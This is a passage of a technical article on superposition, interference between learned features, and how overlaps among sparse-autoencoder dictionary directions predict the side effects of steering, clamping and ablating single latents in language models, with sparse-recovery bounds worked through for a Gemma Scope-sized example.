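# Interference between learned features and the limits of targeted edits to language model behavior

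## Features, dictionaries and edits to a single latent

A language model represents more properties of a text at once than its internal space has dimensions. The directions that represent some properties therefore overlap, and changing one property can alter how strongly another appears to be present. Researchers call this interference. It is a problem for anyone who edits a model's internal representations. For example, weakening a model's representation of gender so that a classifier stops relying on it also moves the model along other directions that overlap with the one for gender.

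### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The numbers it computes for a particular input are called activations. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, which stay the same from one input to the next.

Most of the edits discussed here act on the residual stream, which Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe as a shared communication channel running through the whole model. The stream starts as each token's embedding, a learned vector. Each later component takes the current vector as input and adds its output back. These components are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which transform the vector at a single position. Because the outputs are added to the stream, each one can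 influence every later component, and so can an edit to the stream. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in many of the experiments, the stream has 2,304 dimensions. Below, n is that number and h is the vector at one layer and one token position.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property that the model itself represents: that a passage is in French, that a word begins with S, that a piece of code contains a bug. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction in activation space, and h is approximately a weighted sum of those directions:

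h ≈ f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + …

Here w_i is the unit-length direction of feature i, and f_i is how strongly the feature is present. The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) also argue for it from network architecture. Most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature has a direction. The hypothesis may not hold for every feature. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, covers work that found days and months arranged in circles, and researchers still dispute whether such a circle is one two-dimensional feature or a set of correlated one-dimensional ones.

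A later layer, or a probe (a simple classifier that researchers train on activations), can detect feature i by taking the inner product of h with a readout direction v_i. Shi and colleagues split the result into three parts:

v_i·h = (v_i·w_i) f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (v_i·w_j) f_j + v_i·ξ

The first term is the signal, the sum is cross-talk from every other active feature, and ξ is the part of h that the features do not account for. In the simplest case, the readout direction equals the feature direction, so each cross-talk weight is the overlap of two features (the cosine of the angle between them). Orthogonal features have zero overlap and do not interfere.

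### Superposition

An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold, with pairwise cosines below some small fixed value, grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the use of this extra room to represent more features than there are dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that in a toy network, the vectors of the represented features can be orthogonal as long as the features do not outnumber the dimensions, and have to overlap if they do.

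How much overlapping features interfere depends on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

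The pattern follows from the loss function. In a purely linear network, the loss has one term that falls as the network represents more features and another that grows with the squared overlap of every pair. The increase in the second term always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can remove some of this interference. If only one feature is active and its overlap with another is negative, the false reading of the other feature is also negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and it adds nothing to the loss. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove the false readings caused by small positive overlaps too. Sparse features are rarely active, so they are usually active one at a time, when the ReLU can remove the interference in this way.

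Superposition depends on the angles between features, so the behavior of individual neurons is not enough to determine whether it is present. Shi and colleagues give the example of two orthogonal features rotated by 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features remain orthogonal and do not interfere.

### Three features in a plane

The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Their unit vectors w_1, w_2 and w_3 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so each pair has an overlap of cos 120° = −0.5. Activating feature 1 at strength 1 therefore changes the readouts of features 2 and 3 by −0.5 each.

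| Features active (strength 1) | Readouts of features 1, 2, 3 | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU makes the recovery exact at any strength. When two equally strong features are active, each readout falls to half its true value. If one is less than half as strong as the other, its readout drops to zero. When all three are equally active, the vectors cancel, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

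### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy network the experimenter chooses the features. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model, so researchers have to estimate the directions from activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a two-layer network that they train on a large sample of vectors h from one place in the model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 of them for Google's Gemma 2 models. In the notation used here, an SAE computes

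z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = Σ_j z_j d_j + b

The first line is the encoder, which turns h into m non-negative numbers z_1 to z_m, nearly all of them zero. Each z_j belongs to one learned unit, called a latent, which fires on an input when z_j is above zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds h by adding up the directions d_j of the latents that fired, each scaled by z_j. The directions d_1 to d_m make up the dictionary. In Gemma Scope, every d_j has unit length.

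The function σ enforces the zeros. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest values. A JumpReLU autoencoder, the type in Gemma Scope, passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise sets it to zero. Training then minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖_0

where ‖z‖_0, or L0, is the number of latents that fire. Earlier SAEs penalized the sum of the activations instead of their count. Either way the coefficient λ sets an exchange rate: a higher value gives a shorter description of each input and a less accurate one.

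The residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have between about 16,000 and a million latents, or roughly 7 to 455 for each dimension of the stream. Google has since published Gemma Scope 2, which according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. The widest had about 34 million latents. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents fired per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the widest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

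The unexplained part is called the error term, e = h − ĥ, and it can be large. Li and Subramani used Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 100 active latents per token, and on their prompts the unexplained share of the variance ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22. An edit can still disturb a feature in e, but comparing dictionary directions would not reveal this because the feature has no latent.

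A latent is also distinct from a feature. Lieberum and colleagues adopted the separate word because earlier papers had used "feature" for both, although it is only a hypothesis that the two match. Mismatches are well documented. A wider dictionary may split one latent into several narrower ones. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one supplies its direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a "starts with S" latent that did not fire on the word "short". Such cases are possible because a latent's row of W_enc, which determines when it fires, need not agree with d_j, which determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction and is the part an edit uses.

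### Steering, clamping and ablation

Researchers edit a single latent in three main ways. Each replaces h with a new vector h′ and runs the rest of the network on h′.

- Steering: h′ = h + α d_j
- Clamping: h′ = h + (c − z_j) d_j
- Ablation: h′ = h − z_j d_j

Steering adds a fixed multiple α of the latent's direction to h. Clamping sets the latent to a chosen value c, and ablation is clamping with c = 0. Templeton and colleagues clamped latents at every token position by splitting h into the reconstruction and the error term, setting z_j to c in the reconstruction, and adding the unchanged error term back. Everything except the change in z_j cancels, which gives the formula above.

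All three edits move h along the same line, but by different distances. Steering moves it equally far on every input. Under clamping, the distance depends on how strongly the latent already fires, and the sign can change too, because a clamp at c raises the latent where z_j is below c and lowers it where z_j is above c. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) used plain steering to avoid these sign changes.

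Ablation does nothing at positions where the latent does not fire, which is most positions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), which uses a probe that reads only the final token, reports 548 cases in which ablation had a non-negligible attributed effect. In 213 of them, the latent never fired at the final position, so the edit must have acted through earlier tokens. Some researchers prefer mean-ablation, which sets the latent to its average value, because zero may not be a neutral value for the network. But mean-ablation also shifts h wherever the latent was inactive, so in this respect it is more like steering.

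With the three vectors in the plane, an edit to one feature can either remove interference or create it. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, so that each has a readout of 0.5. Ablating feature 1 also removes its interference with feature 2, whose readout rises to the correct value of 1. But if no feature is active, steering by −1 along w_1 to suppress feature 1 raises the readouts of features 2 and 3 to 0.5 each. A ReLU lets both through, so the network represents two features that the input does not contain.

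Practical edits are often large, which adds to the problem. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to clamp a latent outside its normal range to get interesting results, possibly because related latents normally fire together and the edit moves only one of them. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the latent's observed maximum. Clamping a Golden Gate Bridge latent to 10 times its maximum led the model to identify itself as the bridge. At around 100 times, models typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Under a tenfold clamp, even a direction that overlaps the edited one by only 0.05 moves by about half of the edited latent's normal maximum.

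### Three levels of side effect

A side effect is a change that the edit was not meant to produce. Papers measure side effects at different distances from the edit, so their results are hard to compare without separating them by distance.

The most direct effect of steering is to change the readout of feature i by exactly α(v_i·d_j), whatever the input. Anyone who knows v_i can calculate this change without running the model. But v_i depends on how the later layers read the feature, and the dictionary provides only candidates for it, such as the latent's encoder row or decoder direction.

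Further along is a moved downstream latent, which researchers detect with a second SAE some layers later. If φ_i(h) is the activation of downstream latent i as a function of the edited layer, then for small edits Duan approximates its change as

Δu_i ≈ α ∇φ_i(h)·d_j

The gradient ∇φ_i(h) replaces the fixed readout direction and depends on h, so the same edit can change a downstream latent in one sentence but not in another. In GPT-2 small, Duan steered at layer 8 and counted how many of a fixed set of frequently active latents at layer 10 changed by more than 0.05.

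The last level, and the one users notice, is changed behavior, such as different next-token probabilities, lower test accuracy, or a refusal where the model used to answer. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model a correct program and clamped a latent for code errors to three times its maximum, the model responded with an invented error message, which was the effect they were looking for. In earlier work that Duan cites, SAE steering improved the safety behavior it targeted but unintentionally degraded unrelated capabilities.

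A change at one level does not guarantee a change at the next. An edit that lowers a readout from −0.5 to −1 has no effect past a ReLU, which outputs zero for both values. Clamping a latent to an extreme value, by contrast, can ruin the model's output in a way that no single overlap explains, because later layers then receive vectors unlike any in training.

People usually discover side effects by making the edit, running the model on many inputs and seeing what changed. Duan asks whether statistics available beforehand could reveal them with less computation. The dictionary is an obvious source because it exists before any edit, and a single matrix multiplication gives the overlap between every pair of its directions. Some of these overlaps must be nonzero, because the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions. Whether the overlaps can predict side effects depends on how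 closely the decoder directions match the model's own features, and on whether later layers read those features along similar directions and respond roughly in proportion.

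## How much overlap a crowded dictionary must have

When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, linear algebra sets a small lower limit on how much they overlap. Whether overlaps of this size cause trouble depends on how many latents are active at once, the method used to recover their values, and whether recovery has to succeed on every possible input or only on most of them. Researchers in sparse coding and compressed sensing have studied this problem for decades, asking when a vector with few nonzero entries can be recovered from fewer linear measurements than it has entries.

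One example is a Gemma Scope dictionary for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which has n = 2,304 dimensions, m = 16,384 latents and k = 59 latents active on an average token. The theorems below assume that the features and their directions are known, so the calculations treat each latent as a feature with direction d_j and a strength between −1 and 1. The calculations use only n, m and k, so they describe what any dictionary of this shape can achieve, not what training produced.

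### The smallest possible total

Let D be the matrix whose columns are the unit-length directions d_1 to d_m. The m × m matrix G = DᵀD contains every overlap, since its entry in row i and column j is d_i·d_j. Its diagonal entries are all 1. Shi and colleagues derive a lower bound on the overlaps from the eigenvalues of G. The eigenvalues add up to m, because the diagonal entries do. At most n of them are nonzero, because D has n rows and so G has rank at most n. Their squares add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries of G.

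By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, n numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. Here the sum is m, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least n(m/n)² = m²/n. The diagonal of G accounts for m of this, and the overlaps between different directions must supply the rest:

Σ_{i≠j} (d_i·d_j)² ≥ m²/n − m = m(m − n)/n

The sum has m(m − 1) terms, and the largest of them is at least as big as their average. The coherence μ, which is the largest absolute overlap between any two directions, therefore satisfies

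μ ≥ √( (m − n) / (n(m − 1)) )

This is the Welch bound. In the example it is 0.0193, so some pair of directions must be at least about 1.1 degrees from a right angle.

The total overlap is smallest when the n nonzero eigenvalues all equal m/n, that is, when DDᵀ = (m/n)I. Such a dictionary is a unit-norm tight frame. It covers the space evenly, in that the squared inner products of any vector h with all the directions add up to m/n times the squared length of h. The three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane form a tight frame. The squares of their six off-diagonal entries of −0.5 add up to 3(3 − 2)/2 = 1.5. They also meet the Welch bound, because all their overlaps have the same size. Five vectors in a pentagon form a tight frame too, but their overlaps are unequal, and the largest is 0.81 in absolute value, against a Welch bound of 0.61.

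The bound on the total therefore puts little constraint on the overlap between any particular pair. In the example, the squared overlaps of one latent with all the others must add up to at least 6.1 on average. A dictionary can spread this total evenly, with an overlap of 0.019 between every pair. It can also consist of 2,304 orthogonal directions with about seven copies of each. The total is then almost the same, but most pairs do not overlap at all and some are identical. An edit would have very different side effects in these two dictionaries.

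Widening a dictionary also barely raises the minimum overlap. As m grows, the Welch bound approaches 1/√n, which is 0.0208 when n is 2,304. Going from 16,384 latents to about a million raises the bound only from 0.0193 to 0.0208. If a wider dictionary has much larger overlaps, lack of room does not explain the increase.

### Random directions

Random directions come close to the minimum average without any design. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation*, prove a version of this standard result for vectors whose entries are all ±1/√n with random signs. The overlap of two such vectors is an average of n random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from zero:

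P(|d_i·d_j| > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−nμ²/2)

The sum of this probability over all pairs is less than m² exp(−nμ²/2). For a fixed μ, the number of dimensions n only needs to grow in proportion to log m to keep this sum small, so the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with n.

In the example, the root-mean-square overlap of two random directions is 1/√2304 = 1/48, or 0.0208, which is only 8% above the Welch bound. The largest of the 134 million overlaps is several times bigger. The expected number of pairs with an overlap above 0.13 is less than one, so a coherence of about 0.13 is a reasonable upper estimate for a random dictionary.

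### Recovery from small coherence

Small overlaps are useful only if they let a decoder work out which latents produced h. Suppose two different combinations of at most k latents produce the same h. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k latents that adds up to zero. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, this cannot happen, so at most one combination of k or fewer latents can produce h.

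Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review this argument. The size of the smallest linearly dependent set of directions is called the spark, and any representation that uses fewer than spark/2 directions is the sparsest one possible. Finding the spark means searching through subsets of the dictionary, which is impractical for thousands of directions. Coherence provides a cheap lower bound. For any s latents, the corresponding block of G has ones on its diagonal, and the other entries in each row add up to at most (s − 1)μ in absolute value. If that sum is below 1, the block is invertible and the s directions are independent. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and the sparsest representation is unique whenever

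k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Under the same condition, a decoder can find the representation efficiently. Donoho and Elad, and also Gribonval and Nielsen, proved this for basis pursuit, which looks for the strengths that reproduce h exactly with the smallest sum of absolute values. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proved it for orthogonal matching pursuit. At each step, this algorithm picks the direction that best matches what remains of h, refits the strengths of all the directions picked so far, and subtracts their weighted sum from h.

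With the example's 59 active latents, μ must be below 1/117, or about 0.0085. This is less than half the Welch bound, so no dictionary with 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions can satisfy the condition. A dictionary with that many latents would need at least 7,459 dimensions. In 2,304 dimensions, the guarantee would cover at most 26 active latents even if the dictionary met the Welch bound exactly, and at most four for a random dictionary with a coherence of 0.13.

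But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Bruckstein and colleagues point out that in a matrix of independent Gaussian entries, any n columns are linearly independent with probability 1. The spark is then n + 1, and every representation with up to n/2 nonzero entries is unique. For a random dictionary in 2,304 dimensions, that means 1,152 latents, where coherence certifies four. Coherence misses the difference because it considers only the worst pair and assumes that every other pair is as bad. (Uniqueness alone does not provide a fast way to find the representation, since the general search problem is NP-hard.)

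Tropp also showed that a guarantee based on coherence alone cannot be improved for every dictionary. The condition is tight for dictionaries that have one more vector than dimensions and the same size of overlap between every pair, such as the three vectors in a plane. Their coherence is 0.5, so the condition holds only for k = 1. Uniqueness fails for k = 2 because w_1 + w_2 = −w_3, so a decoder that minimizes the number of features would report feature 3 at strength −1 instead of features 1 and 2. In a sparse autoencoder, strengths are never negative, which rules out this false explanation and leaves features 1 and 2 as the sparsest one.

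### Looking beyond the worst pair

When most overlaps are tiny and a few are large, coherence can be "downright misleading", as Tropp puts it. Tropp's alternative is the cumulative coherence μ_1(k), the largest sum of absolute overlaps between one direction and any k others. It is never larger than kμ, and both algorithms recover every combination of k latents if

μ_1(k − 1) + μ_1(k) < 1

Tropp illustrates the gain with a dictionary of decaying signals. Signal j starts at time j and shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step, so neighboring signals overlap by 1/5, signals two steps apart by 1/25, and so on. The coherence is 0.2, which guarantees recovery only for combinations of up to two signals. But one signal's overlaps with all the others add up to less than 0.5, however many there are, so both algorithms recover any finite combination.

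The example still fails the condition when we use cumulative coherence. In a random dictionary of this shape, the 59 largest overlaps of a typical direction add up to about 3.9, far more than the condition allows. The random dictionary has many moderate overlaps instead of a few large ones, so counting them separately reduces the coherence bound by only about half.

Compressed sensing gets much further with the restricted isometry property, which concerns whole sets of directions. A dictionary has this property at sparsity s, with constant δ_s, if for every vector z with at most s nonzero entries

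(1 − δ_s)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖z‖²

Under the restricted isometry property, sparse combinations keep roughly the length they would have if the directions were orthogonal. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a version of the recovery guarantee due to Candès: if δ_2k is below √2 − 1 (about 0.414), basis pursuit recovers every vector with k nonzero entries, and small amounts of noise cause only small errors. Suitable random dictionaries satisfy the property once the number of dimensions, n, is of order k log(m/k), so n needs to grow only about linearly with the number of active latents, k.

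With k = 59, k ln(m/k) is 332, and 2,304 dimensions is about seven times that. But the theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality, so a factor of seven may not be enough. Random-matrix theory predicts that combinations of a typical set of 2k = 118 random directions have squared lengths up to (1 + √(118/2304))², or 1.50, times what they would be if the directions were orthogonal. The limit is 1.414, so even a random dictionary fails this version of the condition at k = 59. Again, this does not prove that basis pursuit would fail.

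The property is harder to establish for a trained dictionary, because nobody can check every set of 118 latents, but it is sometimes easy to refute. The constant δ_2k is at least as large as the coherence, so a single pair of latents with an overlap above 0.414 breaks the condition, even if the model rarely or never activates the two together.

### Reading every feature with one linear map

Basis pursuit and matching pursuit solve a new problem for each h, whereas a linear probe, a neuron in the next layer and a latent in a standard sparse autoencoder each start from a single inner product of h with a fixed vector. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish linear representation, in which h is a weighted sum of feature directions w_i, from linear accessibility, in which the inner product of h with some fixed vector v_i also recovers each strength f_i.

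Suppose a model represents m features in n dimensions, and every readout v_i·h must be within ε of f_i for every input with at most k active features whose strengths lie between −1 and 1. Order k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Classical compressed sensing, which doesn't require a linear readout, needs only order k log(m/k). Requiring a linear readout therefore raises the number of dimensions needed from roughly linear in k to nearly quadratic. The number of features can still grow exponentially with n, as long as few of them are active together.

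Garg and colleagues prove the upper bound by reading each feature along its own direction. With k features active, each of the others adds an error of at most the coherence μ, so the total error is below kμ. A coherence of ε/k keeps this below ε, and random directions reach that coherence once n is of order (k/ε)² log m. The factor k/ε is squared because coherence shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions.

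The lower bound is harder to prove because the proof must cover every choice of feature directions and readouts. The products v_i·w_j form a matrix of rank at most n with diagonal entries near 1. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that such a matrix must have large rank if all its off-diagonal entries are tiny. Garg and colleagues apply this to every subset of about m/(4k) features and find that if n is too small, each subset contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that the dictionary has so many of these pairs that at least one readout receives interference above ε/k from each of 2k different features. At least k of those interfere with the same sign, so an input that activates these k features together shifts the readout by more than ε.

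Neither bound is informative for the example. Suppose the error must stay below 0.5, so that a cutoff can separate absent features from those at full strength. The construction behind the upper bound then requires about 540,000 dimensions, although 16,384 would be enough to give every latent an orthogonal direction. The proof of the lower bound assumes that ε exceeds k^(3/2)√5/√m, which is 7.9 here, too large a tolerance to be useful for features of strength 1. With ε = 0.5 and 59 active features, the assumption holds only for dictionaries of more than four million features. Garg and colleagues had much sparser inputs in mind, with k on the order of log m, which is about 10 in the example.

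Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout does not help much in the worst case. Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to deciding whether each feature is present or absent, which is what a latent's threshold is used for.

### Feature directions and readout directions

These proofs require v_i·w_j, the product of one feature's readout with another feature's direction, to be small. Garg and colleagues show by construction that this is possible even when the feature directions themselves overlap heavily. Let c_1 to c_m, a and b be unit vectors that are all nearly orthogonal to one another, and let w_i = c_i + 3a and v_i = c_i + 3b. Any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, because they share the component 3a. The readouts are nearly orthogonal to a, so v_i·w_j is close to zero, and an edit along one feature would hardly change the readout of another.

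In this arrangement, if the w_i are scaled to unit length, as decoder directions are in Gemma Scope, each v_i must be about 10 units long to return the right strength. That length also magnifies anything else in h that lies along v_i, including the part that the features do not account for. Garg and colleagues prove that the arrangement is impossible if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, because each readout must then nearly coincide with its own feature's direction, and different features must be nearly orthogonal.

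A separate readout can lower the average error without separating features any better. Shi and colleagues calculate the average squared error when feature strengths are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. For a tight frame, reading each feature along its own direction gives m/n times the error of the best linear readout, or 7.1 times in the example. But the best readout is just that same reading multiplied by n/m. It recovers each feature at 14% of its true strength and shrinks the interference by the same factor, so active and inactive features are no easier to tell apart.

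### Most inputs are not the worst case

A uniform guarantee must cover every set of 59 latents that could be active together. In the example there are about 10^168 such sets, and the proof must allow for one whose overlaps with some readout all push that readout in the same direction. Vompa considers a weaker guarantee. It fixes one set of active features, draws all the directions at random, and considers the probability that any readout has an error above ε.

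The error in one readout is the sum of up to k overlaps, each multiplied by the strength of an active feature. With random directions, the overlaps are as likely to be positive as negative and mostly cancel. Each has variance 1/n, so the sum has a variance of at most k/n. Vompa proves that the chance of an error above ε in a given readout is at most 2 exp(−nε²/(2k)). Adding this up over m readouts, and allowing a total failure probability of δ, gives the condition

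n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

if there is no noise. For fixed ε and δ, the number of dimensions now grows as k log m, where the uniform guarantee needs nearly k². The difference comes from cancellation. If 59 overlaps of 0.0208 all have the same sign, they add up to 1.23. If their signs are random, the typical total is √59 × 0.0208 = 0.16.

With δ set to 1%, solving Vompa's condition for ε gives an error of 0.88 in the example. The values below are all for the same random dictionary, with 59 active features, each of strength 1 or −1.

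| Error in a readout | Size |
|---|---|
| Typical error, √(k/n) | 0.16 |
| Vompa's bound on the largest of all 16,384 errors, with 99% probability | 0.88 |
| Error in a typical readout on the worst input for it | about 3.9 |
| Upper bound from coherence, kμ with μ = 0.13 | 7.7 |

The coherence bound is correct, though it is nearly fifty times the typical error. It covers an input that activates 59 features which each overlap with the one being read as much as the worst pair in the dictionary overlap with each other, and such an input may not exist. The third row uses an input that does exist, which activates the 59 features that overlap most with the one being read, each with the sign that adds most to the error. A random selection of features has practically no chance of matching it.

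Vompa's bound of 0.88 is still too loose to guarantee that a cutoff can separate active from inactive features, which takes an error below 0.5. Guaranteeing this for 59 active features would require about 7,080 dimensions, and 2,304 dimensions are enough for at most 19. The typical error gives a better idea of what happens to a single readout. A feature at strength 1 is more than six times the typical interference of 0.16. Interference can therefore be minor for almost every latent, but there are more than 16,000 inactive ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 15 of these have a readout above 0.5 on a typical input and would be falsely detected alongside the 59 active features.

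Vompa compared this normal approximation with simulations with up to 512 dimensions, 4,096 features and 24 active features, running 40,000 trials for each setting. The predicted failure rates got closer to the simulated ones as failures became rare. The simulated directions were random, so the experiment checks the mathematics but doesn't show whether language models behave this way.

In the same paper, Vompa tested how much an autoencoder gains when its encoder goes beyond a single linear step. On activations from the language model Qwen3-4B, replacing the activations with the output of a standard TopK autoencoder raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. With an encoder that uses matching pursuit, which subtracts each latent's contribution before choosing the next, the loss rose by 0.041, although both autoencoders explained 99.9% of the variance. A second method, which repeatedly corrects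 all the strengths at once, did no better than the standard encoder after four rounds and worse after eight or sixteen. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's success to the few very large strengths in language model activations, which the encoder can remove before it looks for the smaller ones. The result suggests that some of a standard autoencoder's errors come from its one-step encoder, and that the same number of active latents can describe the activations better.

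Vompa's guarantee assumes that the directions are random and that the set of active features is independent of them. Language models probably violate both assumptions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions, so that each raises the readout of the other. Such overlaps do not cancel like random ones. If two active latents overlap by 0.5, one changes the other's readout by half its own strength, about three times the typical interference from all 59 active features in the random dictionary. A latent's close neighbors can therefore matter more than all the overlap forced by the lack of dimensions.

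## What overlap predicts about steering and ablation

Active latents interfere with one another on every input, even without an edit. An edit adds more interference, all along one direction. If later layers read each latent along its own decoder direction, the dictionary alone determines how far the edit moves every other readout, and six testable predictions follow. But a language model's architecture doesn't require later layers to read latents this way, and when they don't, predictions based on overlap can be wrong.

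### From an edit to a readout

Suppose someone edits latent j and wants to know what happens to the readout v_i·h of latent i. Because the inner product is linear, the readout changes by the inner product of v_i with whatever the edit adds to h:

- Steering changes the readout by α(v_i·d_j).
- Clamping to c changes it by (c − z_j)(v_i·d_j).
- Ablation changes it by −z_j(v_i·d_j).

The simplest assumption is that v_i equals d_i. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) makes this assumption in its analysis of interventions. The change in any other readout is then a strength times an overlap, and the coherence μ limits the size of the overlap. Steering therefore changes any other readout by at most |α|μ, and ablation by at most z_jμ.

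In the random dictionary with 2,304 dimensions and 16,384 latents, steering at strength 1 moves a typical other readout by 0.021 and none by more than about 0.13. The 59 active latents already disturb each readout by about 0.16. Steering needs a strength of about √59, or 7.7, before its typical effect matches this existing interference.

Miller and colleagues prove a bound on changes in the model's output that has the same two parts. They compare the output after an ideal edit, which changes one latent and nothing else, with the output of a model that reads every latent along its decoder direction. If k randomly chosen latents are active, with independent strengths of mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared difference, averaged over the choice of edited latent, is at most

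C (m − 1) q (kσ² + α²)

where q is the mean squared overlap between different directions and C depends on how strongly the latents affect the output. The term kσ² comes from interference that exists without the edit, and α² comes from the edit. Lowering the overlaps reduces both. The assumption of mean zero is optimistic for a sparse autoencoder, whose latents never have negative strengths, because interference from positive overlaps then adds up instead of canceling.

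### How many readouts one edit can move

A latent cannot overlap strongly with everything. In a tight frame, the squared overlaps of d_j with all the directions, including itself, add up to m/n, which leaves m/n − 1 for all the other latents together. If N of them overlap with d_j by at least t in absolute value, they use up at least Nt² of this total, so

N ≤ (m/n − 1)/t²

In the example, m/n − 1 is 6.11.

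| Overlap of at least | Largest possible number of other latents | Share of the dictionary | Expected number in a random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 611 | 3.7% | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 67 | 0.4% | practically 0 |

The bound is loose for a random dictionary because the total consists of thousands of tiny overlaps. A latent reaches the bound only if it overlaps with some latents by exactly t and with the rest not at all.

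Stronger edits change the readouts of more latents. To move a readout by at least τ, an edit of strength α needs an overlap of at least τ/|α|, so at most (m/n − 1)α²/τ² readouts can move by that much. Doubling the strength quadruples this limit. For a change of 0.5, the limit is 611 latents at strength 5 and 2,444 at strength 10.

A trained dictionary is not exactly a tight frame, and an individual latent's total can be much larger than 6.11. Anyone who has the dictionary can compute each latent's total or count its large overlaps, so the bound is more useful as a diagnostic. If steering at strength 1 moved 2,000 readouts by 0.1 or more, either the dictionary would be far from a tight frame or the readouts would not follow the decoder directions.

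### Six predictions

If readouts follow the decoder directions, and later layers respond in proportion to the readouts once a bias has removed small values, then six predictions about side effects follow from overlap.

| Prediction | What overlap implies | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The change in a readout is the edit's strength times the overlap. | Closely overlapping latents move each other no more than others do, or doubling the strength does not double the change. |
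| Symmetry | At equal strength, editing latent j moves latent i as much as editing i moves j. | One edit in a pair has a much larger effect on the other latent than the reverse edit does. |
| Crowding | Latents with close neighbors cause more side effects. | Crowded and isolated latents cause equally many at the same strength. |
| Orthogonality | Removing the overlap removes the side effect. | Latents with orthogonal directions still move each other. |
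| Threshold | Biases suppress the effects of small overlaps. | Silent latents respond even to small overlaps. |
| Constancy | The same edit has the same effect in every context. | The effect changes in size or sign between contexts. |

Tests of symmetry and constancy have to allow for the kind of edit. Even if the overlap account is correct, two ablations can have unequal effects because one latent was firing more strongly. Dividing each effect by the activation strength the ablation removed makes the comparison fair.

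Crowding depends on how a latent's overlaps are distributed as well as on their total. In a tight frame, every latent has the same total squared overlap with the others, so steering any latent at strength α produces the same total squared change in the other readouts (6.11α² in the example). A crowded latent concentrates this change in a few neighbors, so it will seem to cause more side effects than an isolated latent if the experimenter counts only changes above some cutoff.

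Because of the threshold, the predictions about size and constancy can hold exactly for readouts but fail for the activations that follow them. Suppose a latent fires when its readout exceeds 0.5, and its current readout is 0.16. An edit must raise the readout by more than 0.34 to affect the activation. That requires an overlap above 0.34 at strength 1, but only above 0.034 at strength 10. If the latent is already firing, the whole change in readout carries over to its activation.

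Biases have costs and limits of their own. According to Shi and colleagues, a nonlinear decoder that suppresses small, rare interference also shrinks the values of the features that are really present. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive the bias that a sparse autoencoder should learn if each latent's encoder and decoder share one unit-length direction:

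b_i = −Σ_{j≠i} (d_i·d_j) E[z_j | latent i fires]

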